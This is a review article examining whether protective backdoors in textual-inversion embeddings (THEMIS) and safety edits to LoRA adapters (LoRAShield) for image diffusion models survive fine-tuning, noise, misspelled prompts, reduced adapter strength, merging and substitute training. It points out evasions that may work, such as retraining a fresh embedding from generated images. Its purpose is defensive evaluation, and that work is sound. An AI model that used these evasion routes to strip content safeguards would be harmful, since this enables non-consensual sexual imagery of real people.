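# Whether content restrictions built into shared image and language model components survive later modification

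## What is shared, how restrictions are built in, and what users change

A generative model is a program that produces text or images on request. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, a large file of learned numbers. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it. Users of these open models also train small add-on files that let a model produce a new face, product or drawing style, and share them on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. A *shared component* is any part of a model that someone publishes for others to download and combine: a word embedding, an adapter, a text encoder, or the full pretrained *base model* to which embeddings and adapters attach.

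Publishers of components often want to allow some uses and prevent others. A woman who shares a file of her own likeness may welcome portraits but object to pornography. A developer may want an image model that draws no nudity for anyone. A licence can forbid the unwanted use and a separate filter can block it, but neither is part of the component. An *embedded restriction* is a limit on output stored in the component's own numbers, so it is copied with the file. But anyone who downloads the file can change those numbers, and users often have ordinary reasons to do so.

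### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image models, uses the design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It generates images with a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder.

Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle on a beach. The text encoder splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, in a table. It then processes the embeddings together into a numerical description of the whole sentence. The picture starts as random noise on a compressed grid, much smaller than the final image. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, removes some of it and repeats for 25 to 1,000 steps, using the description each time. The image decoder then expands the finished grid into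 pixels in a single pass.

The words reach the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention, which sits in many layers of the denoising network and computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here Q (the queries) comes from the half-finished image, K and V (the keys and values) come from the encoded sentence, and d is the length of each query. Each region of the image compares its query with the keys and takes in a blend of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A region that is turning into a wheel will draw mostly on the value for "bicycle". The model weights that produce K and V therefore control how each word affects the image, so they are a natural place to restrict particular words.

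Newer models keep this division of labour but use a different type of denoising network. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) describes a move from the U-Net, which Rombach and colleagues used, to transformers, the type of network behind language models. These systems still depend on large pretrained text encoders. In one design, from *Semantic Routing* (2026), the encoder is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, while the denoising network has about 2.24 billion.

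### Where embeddings and adapters enter

A learned word embedding enters at the very start, in the lookup table. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced *textual inversion*, a way of adding one invented word to a model's vocabulary. The creator supplies three to five pictures of a subject. The training program adds noise to a picture, gives the model a neutral sentence containing the new word, and adjusts the word's embedding so that the model predicts the noise better. In symbols, it looks for the embedding v that minimises the average of

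‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c(v))‖²

where ε is the noise the program added, z the noisy compressed picture, t the step, c(v) the encoded sentence and ε_θ the denoising network's guess. Everything except v stays frozen. Anyone with the same base model can then add the new embedding to the table and use the invented word in sentences of their own.

A *LoRA adapter* enters further along and changes more. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the technique for language models. Full retraining of a weight matrix W would mean storing a new number for every entry. The adapter instead stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the model runs with

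W + αBA

where α is a scale that the user sets. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the rank is the width of B and the height of A), the adapter holds 16,000. Since the change is a plain addition, a user can fold it permanently into W, subtract it again, or add several adapters to the same matrix. In Hu and colleagues' example with GPT-3, a language model of 175 billion parameters, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Image adapters commonly alter the attention layers of the denoising network.

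These differences show in the file sizes. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 30 kilobytes and a fully fine-tuned model at more than 5 gigabytes. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical adapter at about 100 megabytes. An adapter is therefore some 3,000 times the size of an embedding, and a base model is at least 50 times the size of an adapter. The small parts also depend on the large one. For example, embeddings made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are not interchangeable, because their vectors contain 768 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

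Adapters are in everyday use. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 22.3% of requests to a commercial image service used at least one adapter. Of the 874 adapters in its data, about 90% ran with no more than two base models, though five ran with 18 or more. Language-model adapters are also widely shared. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites a snapshot of 156,438 public adapter repositories, in which the top tenth accounted for 94.2% of downloads.

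### Restrictions inside and outside the weights

The simplest safeguard is a filter that inspects the output. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with one that turned explicit images black, as *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Such a filter can work well enough on a company's own servers, but when the model runs on a user's computer, public code and weights make the filter easy to disable, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues observed in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). The model can also still generate everything it could before the filter was added, which *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives as a reason to change the model itself.

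Developers can try to prevent the problem by removing explicit images from the training data, but this takes a lot of computing and has worked only partly. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of processor time. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through that model, a detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

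Embedded restrictions require fewer resources because they start from a component that already exists or that the creator is training anyway. For a word embedding, the method is a *protective backdoor*. A backdoor is a trained response that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A protective one, such as Wu and colleagues' THEMIS, responds to forbidden words with a harmless image. For an adapter, a platform can edit the finished file so that forbidden words have the same effect in cross-attention as harmless ones, as Chen and colleagues do with LoRAShield. For a base model, the method is *concept erasure*, which changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen subject, style or kind of content. Gandikota and colleagues do this by training the denoising network to steer away from a named concept.

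These restrictions differ widely in how much they cover. One built into an embedding or adapter applies only while that component is in use. A user can still make the forbidden kind of picture with an ordinary base model, but the restriction is meant to keep a particular person, product or style out of it. Erasure from a base model is meant to cover every picture the model makes. Some restrictions fall in between. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) erases concepts in the text encoder alone, then attaches that encoder to another image model, Flux, and to models with LoRA adapters. The restriction moves with the encoder, so a user can lose it by loading an unedited encoder.

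Users can't switch off erasure as they can a filter, but those who have the model's weights can continue training it. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", which is reasonable as a comparison with filters but doesn't account for further training.

### What a downloader may change

Some changes that could weaken a restriction are part of normal use, and others make little sense unless the user wants the restriction gone.

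| Modification | What the user does | Innocent or deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the component | Trains the downloaded file further on new material | May be innocent, for instance to improve a likeness. Training directly on forbidden material usually is not. |
| Perturb or cut the component | Makes small random changes to its numbers, or deletes some of them | Usually deliberate with an embedding. People do prune large models innocently, to save memory. |
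| Merge the component with others | Combines several adapters or models in one set of weights | May be innocent. Pairing a subject with a style is everyday use. |
| Fine-tune the base model | Trains the model underneath and leaves the component alone | May be innocent. The user may simply have downloaded a version that somebody else fine-tuned. |
| Replace the base model | Loads the component into a different model | May be innocent, by preference or by mistake. |
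| Train a substitute | Makes images with the restricted component and trains a new component on them | Deliberate in nearly every case. |

It appears to be easy to use an adapter with the wrong base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked a random sample of 80 public language-model adapters against two specified families of base model. Among the adapters that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model. Many of these would work well on their intended model, so the figure reflects what would happen to a user who did not check the base model more than it reflects the quality of the adapters.

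After a developer erases a concept from a base model, further training can bring it back in two ways. *Resurgence* is the concept's return after training on other material, which can happen to a user who never wanted it back. *Relearning* means training the model directly on the erased concept. This difference matters more for enforcement than their technical similarity, because a restriction that only relearning defeats still holds for most users, while one that ordinary fine-tuning defeats can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

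Training a substitute is the hardest case for any embedded restriction because the user stops using the protected file. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that downloaders lack the pictures or the skill to make their own embedding. Chen and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could train a substitute using an adapter's output, and describe their aim as making misuse harder.

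### Measuring what remains

*Persistence* is how much of a restriction or backdoor remains after a stated modification. To measure it, researchers generate images from forbidden prompts before and after the change and calculate the *protection success rate*, the share of images that do not show the forbidden content. Wu and colleagues explain this rate with eight images from a prompt that asked for nudity. Five showed a red teapot (the backdoor's harmless response), two showed people in ordinary clothes, and one showed a naked body. Seven of the eight are acceptable, so the rate is 87.5%. Studies of attacks instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden or attacker-chosen output, which is 12.5% in this example.

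The teapot appeared in only five of the eight images, or 62.5%. The two clothed figures count as successes even though the model may have just ignored a word in the prompt, as image models often do. A protection success rate therefore needs a baseline. In Wu and colleagues' tests, embeddings with no restriction scored between 2% and 47%, depending on the model and the kind of content. Suppose a protected embedding falls from 87.5% to 60% after some modification, in a setting where an unprotected one scores 47%. The success rate has dropped by a little under a third, but its margin over the baseline has shrunk by about two thirds.

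The result also depends on whether people or software do the counting. Wu and colleagues asked 100 people whether each image matched its prompt. Chen and colleagues used an automatic nudity detector, then looked at the images it had flagged from protected adapters and judged many to be false alarms.

A persistence figure also means little unless it is reported with the modification and its strength. "Survives fine-tuning" could refer to a few steps on pictures of cats or to prolonged training on the forbidden subject. An adapter's scale α matters too, because lowering it weakens the adapter's restriction along with its other effects.

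A high protection score can also reflect a loss of normal image quality. Wu and colleagues took embeddings made of two or three vectors and deleted one vector from each. The protection success rate stayed at 91% or higher, but the images no longer resembled the subject. The attacker therefore gained nothing by this route, but the result doesn't show that the restriction was strong, because there was little left to protect. Merging can produce similarly misleading scores. When Chen and colleagues merged an *unprotected* adapter with five others in turn, its nudity score fell from 0.63 to between 0.06 and 0.22 in four of the five cases. Most of the added adapters changed clothing, backgrounds, poses or faces, and those changes alone seem to have removed the nudity. A low score for a protected adapter after the same merges is therefore weak evidence that its restriction survived.

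Testing of language models has similar gaps. *TamperBench* (2026) found that studies of tampering differ so much in their attacks, assumptions and measures that their results are hard to compare. It tested 21 open models under nine attacks, measuring both safety and usefulness. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer was known to have reported testing adversarial fine-tuning on it before release.

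## Experiments on restrictions in shared word embeddings

One team produced most of the evidence on whether restrictions in word embeddings last. In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed training a protective backdoor into a learned word. The same four researchers presented a longer version, THEMIS, at a security conference in February 2025.

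One example in the paper is an embedding of the Eiffel Tower. The creator is happy for people to make paintings and app icons of the tower, but does not want anyone to fake a photograph of it on fire. With THEMIS, a prompt that combines the embedding's new word with "on fire" produces a red teapot.

### How the backdoor gets into the embedding

The creator needs pictures of the subject, a list of forbidden words and pictures of something harmless. The experiments used five pictures of each subject and two of each harmless object. Training then looks for the embedding v that minimises the average of

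‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c(v))‖² + λ · Σᵢ ‖ε − ε_θ(zᵢ, t, c(v, wᵢ))‖²

The first term is the usual loss for textual inversion, where z is a noisy picture of the tower and c(v) is an encoded sentence containing the new word. The second term adds up the same kind of error over all the forbidden words. Here the sentence contains both the new word and a forbidden word wᵢ, and zᵢ is a noisy picture of the teapot. λ weights the second term.

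One vector can produce both a tower and a teapot because the text encoder processes the words of a sentence together, so the new word's effect depends on the words around it. The forbidden words keep their normal embeddings, which contain nothing about this particular teapot, so the vector used for the tower must also hold whatever the model needs to draw the teapot.

The full loss is slow to compute when the list of forbidden words is long, because the program runs the denoising network separately for each one. With ten forbidden words, training took nearly 5.5 times as long as normal. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a random draw. For each training example, the program has probability β of using a normal sentence and a picture of the tower. Otherwise it picks a forbidden word at random and uses a picture of the teapot.

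With β at 0.5, batches of ten and 10,000 steps, the program processes 100,000 examples, about half of them normal. Ten forbidden words would split the other half, with roughly 5,000 examples each, and a longer list would not increase the total. The teapots come out less accurate, but their quality doesn't matter. For Stable Diffusion, the authors found it better to keep the two-term loss and compute the second term for a random selection of the forbidden words.

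The creator also has to account for synonyms, since restricting "fire" does little if "aflame" still works. THEMIS groups forbidden words with similar embeddings and assigns each group its own harmless image. Using separate images reduces competition with the subject, which would otherwise make the embedding work less well with ordinary prompts.

The choice of harmless image also affects how well the protection works. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues achieved a protection success rate of 100% with a plain logo, but only 67% with an ordinary picture of the subject, such as an intact tower in response to a request for a burning one. Showing the model the same tower with and without the forbidden word trains the embedding to ignore the rest of the prompt, and harmless instructions also lost some of their effect.

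### How well it blocks forbidden prompts

In the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an earlier research model, Latent Diffusion, which has a different text encoder. They took four kinds of forbidden content from OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL-E. The 100 raters were all aged 21 to 30. The researchers did not ask them about protection, and mixed in harmless images to disguise the study's purpose. The table gives the protection success rates.

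| Forbidden content | Latent Diffusion, ordinary embedding | Latent Diffusion, protected | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The protected embeddings did much better in every case, but 47% is a surprisingly high score for an embedding with no protection. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*. Ordinary textual inversion doesn't limit the length of the vector it learns for a new word, and that length is often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for normal words. A vector this long overwhelms information about the word's position in the sentence, and the text encoder's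 later layers can barely change its direction. The other words in the prompt then have less effect on the image. In their example, a prompt for a painting of a dog wearing a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. If the word "naked" is ignored in the same way, an unprotected embedding will appear to be protected.

Kim and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the vector's length and training only its direction, which makes the model follow prompts more closely. Ordinary embeddings trained this way would probably score lower on protection, because the model would also follow forbidden words more closely. Wu and colleagues used the older training method, so their results do not show how well a protective backdoor would work with the newer one.

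The Latent Diffusion results in the 2025 paper also appear in the 2023 preprint, where Wu and colleagues attributed them to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The protection rates are the same, and the similarity scores for protected embeddings under forbidden prompts match to four decimal places. The 2025 label is probably correct, because the preprint describes a vector of 1,280 numbers and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768. Whichever label is right, the two papers provide one set of results for a single model, and only the Stable Diffusion 2.1 results are new.

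The raters did not always agree either. In the test of sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the protected embedding scored 97%, many raters thought six images showed what the embedding should have blocked. A creator worried about pictures of a real person might agree with them.

Protection made the models modestly worse in ordinary use. The researchers compared generated images with the original pictures using CLIP, a model that can score the similarity of images and text. The score for harmless prompts fell in six of the eight comparisons. The largest drop, from 0.850 to 0.796, was again for sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

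The backdoor also worked with wording that the training had not covered. Training always placed the forbidden word in a similar position, but moving it elsewhere in the sentence left protection at 99% or higher. After training on "on fire", protection was 99.5% for the word "fire" alone. Synonyms missing from the list also triggered the backdoor, more reliably when they were close in meaning to a listed word. Some did not produce the harmless image, but the forbidden content still rarely appeared. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training also makes the embedding combine less well with words close in meaning to the forbidden ones.

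### Changing the embedding or the prompt

These results all concern unaltered embeddings. To test whether the restrictions survive modification, Wu and colleagues changed either the embedding or the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the embedding still worked normally and the forbidden content appeared.

Deleting vectors failed by this standard because it destroyed the likeness, though protection stayed between 91% and 99%. In an embedding made of three vectors, the first seemed to hold the subject's shape, the second its colour and texture, and the third the background, so deleting any one removed that part of the image.

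As random noise in the embedding increased, the protection rate first fell to a low of about 93% and then rose again. At moderate levels, the noise damaged the harmless image more than the subject, so the backdoor weakened slightly while the embedding remained usable. At higher levels, the protection rate rose only because the model could no longer draw a recognisable version of the subject the user wanted. The most informative result is therefore the low of about 93%, which is still a high rate of protection.

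Misspelling the forbidden words worked a little better for the attacker. Eight misspellings of four words gave protection rates of 89% to 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The misspellings still usually triggered the backdoor, probably because their embeddings were close to those of the correct words. But at 89%, about one image in nine showed the forbidden content, so someone who can generate hundreds of images at home would soon get a usable one.

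The researchers also added noise to the forbidden word's embedding without changing the protected file. Protection remained high, apparently because the noise destroyed the word's meaning before it was enough to evade the backdoor.

A more capable attacker might replace the forbidden word with a substitute that has the same effect. Wu and colleagues tried two automated searches for substitute phrases and trained a new word embedding to represent the forbidden content. One search found phrases so close to the forbidden words that they still triggered the backdoor. The other search and the new embedding avoided the trigger and produced forbidden content, but the subject largely disappeared from the picture.

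This evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of CLIP scores and sample images, with no protection rates from human raters. The two papers also report different text scores for the trained substitute, though its image score is the same in both. The text score, which measures how well the picture matches the forbidden content, is 0.2001 in the preprint and 0.2701 in the 2025 paper. If the lower score is correct, the substitute hardly worked. The higher score is slightly above that of the real forbidden word.

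In the preprint, Wu and colleagues suggest that two learned words in one prompt compete because training pushes each to impose its own features on the picture. If so, the attack failed mainly because learned words generally combine poorly, and the backdoor contributed little. Methods that make learned words combine better could remove that obstacle.

### Further training on the embedding's own images

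In the test closest to ordinary fine-tuning, the user generated normal pictures with the protected embedding and continued training the embedding on them. Protection stayed above roughly 90%, and the similarity scores barely changed.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. Training adjusts the embedding according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. These pictures were generated with the embedding, so it already fits them well. The loss and gradient are therefore small, and the embedding hardly changes. The backdoor has no special protection, but this training does little to remove it.

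This reasoning depends on where the pictures come from. Write U for the first term of the THEMIS loss and B for the sum in the second. If the original training has converged, the finished embedding satisfies

∇U + λ∇B ≈ 0

The pull from the pictures of the subject balances the pull from the pictures of the teapot, but neither has to be zero. If a user continues training on real photographs of the subject, without the teapot pictures, only the first pull remains, and the embedding could drift away from its backdoor. A user might do this innocently to improve a likeness. Wu and colleagues tested only self-generated pictures, for which the argument for small updates is strongest.

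The published results also cover only about 1,400 steps, while the original training ran for 10,000. Small updates may add up over a longer run, though the flat results show no sign of it.

### Users who train an embedding of their own

In all of these tests, the attacker keeps using the protected embedding or an altered copy of it. A user could instead start from an ordinary word and train a new embedding on pictures made with the protected one, using only harmless prompts. The small-gradient argument would not apply, because the new embedding starts far from a good fit and has to change a lot. The training pictures would contain no teapots, so the backdoor has no obvious way to pass into the new embedding. The likeness might suffer, since the new embedding would learn from imperfect images of the subject. Wu and colleagues did not test this method, which is the most important gap in their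 evidence.

The paper's threat model (its assumptions about what an attacker can do) excludes this because it assumes users lack either the pictures or the skill. The paper argues that users with both would have no need to download the embedding.

The first reason is weak for many subjects, because anyone can find pictures of the Eiffel Tower, celebrities or published artworks. It is more convincing for a private person or an unreleased product, but someone who has the embedding can use it to generate the pictures. Wu and colleagues list generated images among the training pictures for THEMIS in their conference slides, which suggests that such images are good enough to learn from.

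The second reason conflicts with the paper's own experiments. A user who can continue training a protected embedding on its own images already has the software and pictures needed to train a new one. The attacker who trains a substitute for a forbidden word also knows how to make embeddings. According to the instructions published with THEMIS, training an embedding with the backdoor takes 20 to 50 minutes on a machine with two consumer graphics cards. An unprotected copy would need only the simpler, standard procedure.

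People train such components to misuse someone's likeness. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites studies that found thousands of non-consensual deepfake models on Civitai. The uploaders evidently trained these models on pictures they had obtained, and did not need the person depicted to publish an embedding first.

*Catch You Everything Everywhere* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with THEMIS, makes the more realistic assumption that the attacker has enough computing power and lacks only access to the original pictures. The paper acknowledges that someone who could collect such pictures could train an embedding directly, and it excludes that case. But it counts retraining the embedding among the attacks that a defence should face.

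THEMIS can still be useful against casual misuse. It stops people who download an embedding and type a forbidden prompt, and it seems to stop simple tampering with the file. Many users will never try more than that. The tests do not show that it would stop someone willing to spend an hour making a copy.

### What the creator has to give up

According to the preprint, an embedding has only 1,280 numbers to describe both the subject and every harmless image. When Wu and colleagues trained one embedding with three groups of forbidden words, protection was 94%, 96% and 100%, but the harmless images began to merge, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue both came out in the shape of the red teapot.

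This does no harm by itself, since the picture still isn't the forbidden one. The effect on the subject is more serious. In tests with up to eight groups of 8 to 15 synonyms each, protection stayed at about 94% or higher, but ordinary images got worse as the list grew. Using two or three vectors for the new word helped, though it made the file slightly larger.

The backdoor can also block too much. When Wu and colleagues varied the wording of the forbidden prompts more widely during training, the harmless image began to appear for arbitrary words, so they varied only the normal prompts. They acknowledge that some over-blocking remains and attribute the drop in ordinary image quality to it. They do not report how often a harmless prompt produces a teapot, which might matter to a creator who forbids "fire" but wants to allow images of the tower under fireworks.

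THEMIS may also block too little, because it depends on a list of words and people can describe a forbidden scene without using any of them. The authors say they cannot prove that the method stops every unsafe prompt. They argue that a roundabout description is also less likely to produce the harmful picture, and their results for synonyms are consistent with this. But those results cover only replacements for a single word, so they would not reveal whether a longer description might contain enough separate clues to produce the scene.

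The method also requires the original pictures, so a platform that holds thousands of finished embeddings cannot protect them, and neither can a creator who no longer has the pictures. Wu and colleagues leave a method that works without training data to future work, and Chen and colleagues later built one for LoRA adapters.

Even with the pictures, good settings are hard to find. The balance β must be chosen carefully because raising it improves the likeness but weakens the backdoor. The number of steps, the number of pictures and the variation in the prompts also matter. The released code comes with two finished embeddings, partly because finding suitable settings can take so much effort. Creators would therefore have to do a harder version of the training that the threat model assumes downloaders cannot do.

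### Replication and later work

The released code and embeddings let other researchers check the basic effect. The instructions describe two experiments, which cover blocking and normal use on the two base models. According to the instructions, a run succeeds if the teapot appears and four CLIP scores fall within stated ranges. The experiments do not repeat the ratings by 100 people or the attacks on the embedding, and no independent team appears to have published a replication of those attacks.

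Later work has mostly applied the idea beyond word embeddings. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark for language models, describes the protective use of backdoors as a small but growing field. It cites models that hide certain abilities until the user supplies a password, and others that work only for authorised users. It covers whole language models, so it provides little information about a word embedding of about a thousand numbers.

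Zhang, Xie and Chen (2026) combine blocking with tracing. Like THEMIS, their method restricts harmful content only when it appears together with a personalised identity, and it adds a watermark to show where an image came from. An earlier scheme by Feng and colleagues relies on tracing alone. A platform gives each user a slightly different version of an embedding, and a decoder can recover that version's serial number from the images. A watermark cannot prevent the first harmful picture, but it may deter users who know that the platform can identify them, and it does not depend on a list of forbidden words.

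*PersGuard* (2025) deals with persistence more directly. It places a backdoor in the base model to stop people from training that model on protected pictures of someone. Its designers expected this later training to gradually remove the backdoor, so they added a loss term that simulates the training and rewards the model for keeping the backdoor through it. The THEMIS loss has no such term, so any persistence its embeddings show is a by-product of training them to block.

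## Experiments on restrictions edited into LoRA adapters

Unlike THEMIS, LoRAShield adds its restriction to a finished adapter. Chen and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented it at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. With LoRAShield, a woman who uploads an adapter trained on photographs of her face tells the platform what the adapter must not draw. The platform edits the adapter's weights without seeing the photographs and publishes only the edited version.

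The scheme assumes that a downloader fully controls the edited adapter and the image model but has neither the training images nor the unedited adapter. This assumption is reasonable for new uploads, but if an adapter is already in circulation, earlier downloaders keep their unedited copies.

### How the edit works

The edit targets the weight matrices that turn encoded text into keys and values in cross-attention. Let W be one of these matrices in the base model and D = BA the adapter's change to it. Write f for the encoding of a forbidden word and h for that of a harmless one. The program looks for a new change D̂ that minimises the average of

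‖f(W + αD̂) − h(W + αD)‖²

The first part is the edited adapter's response to the forbidden word, and the second is the original adapter's response to the harmless word. If the two match, "nude" affects the picture the same way as, say, "clothed".

The base model can already generate nudity, and its weights W do not change, so the edited adapter has to cancel the base model's response to the word as well as its own. Because an adapter affects every prompt while it is in use, the restriction should also cover people the adapter was never trained to draw. A THEMIS embedding, by contrast, affects only prompts that contain its invented word.

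Minimising this loss alone would damage the adapter's normal output, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the original:

η‖D̂ − D‖²

where η sets the penalty's weight.

Two further measures deal with synonyms. The first assumes that words with similar meanings have similar encodings, so the match should hold for every encoding within a small distance of f. Searching all of those encodings would be slow, so the program perturbs the weights instead. At each step it finds a small weight change that increases the alignment loss, then adjusts D̂ to reduce the loss calculated with that change in place. An edit that works despite these changes should also work for slightly different wording. This training might also make the restriction more resistant to later modification, but the perturbations are tiny, and Chen and colleagues use them only to cover more words.

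For the second measure, a language model supplies five synonyms of the forbidden word, which serve as forbidden words, and five antonyms, which serve as harmless ones. For "modern", these might include "contemporary" and "archaic". If a word has no useful antonym, the program uses the encoding of an empty prompt instead.

The program makes ten of these adjustments to D̂ as a full matrix, because adjusting the thin matrices B and A directly can be unstable. It then has to return D̂ to the adapter's original size. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms in order of importance:

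D̂ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a unit vector, and the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. If the original adapter had rank r, the program keeps the first r terms and splits each one between a new B and a new A. No matrix of rank r is closer to D̂ than the sum of these terms, and the size of the error is σᵣ₊₁, the first value left out.

Chen and colleagues found that this step had little effect on the results, but all the adapters they trained had a rank of 128, which leaves plenty of room for both the adapter's subject and the restriction. A rank-8 adapter would have to fit both into eight terms, and might lose more of one or the other.

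### Results on unmodified adapters

Chen and colleagues trained adapters for a 3D-rendering style, a pixel-art style, a cat and Donald Trump. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular variants of it, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, and generated 500 images for each combination. For the two style adapters, they restricted nudity and scored the images with NudeNet, an automatic detector.

| Base model | Style | Nudity score, unedited | Nudity score, edited |
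|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3D rendering | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pixel art | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 3D rendering | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| DreamShaper | Pixel art | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 3D rendering | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Realistic Vision | Pixel art | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The score appears to be the share of images that the detector flagged. If so, the protection success rate for the edited adapters was between 87% and 98%, and the true rate was probably higher, since Chen and colleagues found false alarms among the flagged images.

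The evidence is weaker for the cat and Trump adapters, where the forbidden content was blood. The paper used no blood detector, only a CLIP score for how closely the images matched the forbidden word. Editing lowered that score by 1.4 to 3.0 points from a starting level of 14 to 15, compared with a drop of 3.7 to 7.2 points for nudity. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP is not very sensitive to small local changes, so the scores may understate how well the restriction worked. Still, adapters of real people are the main reason for the method, and the paper has no detector-based score for them. In a demonstration with a celebrity adapter downloaded from Civitai, the original produced sexual images and the edited version did not when given the same prompt. This shows that the edit can work on an adapter somebody else trained, but one example does not give a success rate.

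Harmless prompts worked almost as well after editing. Their CLIP scores fell in eight of the twelve combinations of adapter and base model, but never by more than 0.56 points on scores of about 25 to 35. Chen and colleagues also compared editing with changing the random noise from which a picture starts. By one measure of visual similarity, editing always changed the pictures less. This is weak evidence that editing preserved them, since different starting noise usually gives a completely different picture. By FID, which compares whole sets of images, editing the cat adapter changed its output more than new starting noise did on all three base models.

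LoRAShield took about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory to edit an adapter. Chen and colleagues report that Gandikota and colleagues' method for erasing a concept from a base model takes about 6,100 seconds and 17.8 gigabytes. At 14 seconds each, one processor could edit 100,000 adapters in roughly 16 days, so computing requirements would not stop a large platform from using LoRAShield.

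The two measures for synonyms made little difference in the published tests. With the 3D-rendering adapter on DreamShaper, the basic alignment loss and penalty alone reduced the nudity score to 0.02, and adding either measure reduced it to zero. The CLIP score for the forbidden word fell from 14.60 with neither measure to 14.20 with both. But the full method scored 15.53 in the main test with the same adapter and base model, so this 0.40 drop is smaller than the 1.33 difference between the full method's own two results.

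Existing prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safeguards are a better test of wording. The edited adapter also scored much lower for nudity than the unedited one on these prompts. However, nobody had tailored them to this adapter. Someone with the file on their own computer could search for wording that defeats its particular restriction, which would be a harder test.

### Adapter strength and a newer image model

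The simplest change a user can make is to turn the adapter down. Suppose the platform edits the adapter at full strength and the match is perfect. If the user then sets the strength to s, the response to the forbidden word becomes

f(W + sD̂) = (1 − s) · fW + s · h(W + D)

This is a blend of the base model's ordinary response to the forbidden word and the harmless response. At a strength of 0.4, 60% of the ordinary response is back. Even so, in tests with the 3D-rendering adapter on DreamShaper, Chen and colleagues found that the nudity score stayed low at strengths of 0.4 and above. They argue that attackers have little reason to go lower because the adapter's style or subject fades too. This argument is good for adapters that reproduce a person's likeness, which is useless to an attacker once the person is unrecognisable, but less convincing for style adapters, since a faint version of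 the style may be all the user wants.

Stable Diffusion 3 needs a different version of the edit because it uses a transformer and three text encoders. Chen and colleagues gave the attention layers random noise in place of a half-finished image and trained the adapter so that the layers' outputs for forbidden and harmless text matched. This took about 30 seconds and nearly 1 gigabyte per adapter. CLIP scores for forbidden content were between 10.4 and 14.3, similar to those for edited adapters on the older models. But the paper reports no scores for unedited adapters on Stable Diffusion 3 and no nudity scores, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result is due to the edit. The approach should work with other architectures, but how well is still largely unknown.

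### Merging with other adapters

Merging is the only test in the paper that combines the edited adapter with other people's weights. Chen and colleagues merged the 3D-rendering adapter on DreamShaper with five popular adapters from Civitai, all at full strength. They ran the same merges with the unedited adapter as the baseline that a persistence test needs.

| Added adapter | Nudity score, unedited | Nudity score, edited |
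|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Clothing adjustment | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Background | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Traditional costume | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity face | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the edited adapter's performance is stable under merging. Only the clothing and background results offer much support for this, because in the other three merges the unedited adapter also scored just 0.06 to 0.10.

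The clothing result is the most useful because the unedited adapter still scored 0.70 after the merge. The edited adapter scored 0.08, so most of the restriction survived, but this was four times its score before the merge, which suggests that the restriction weakened somewhat. For the background adapter, the unedited version scored 0.22 and the edited version scored 0.02. This is also evidence of protection, though the lower baseline makes it a less demanding test.

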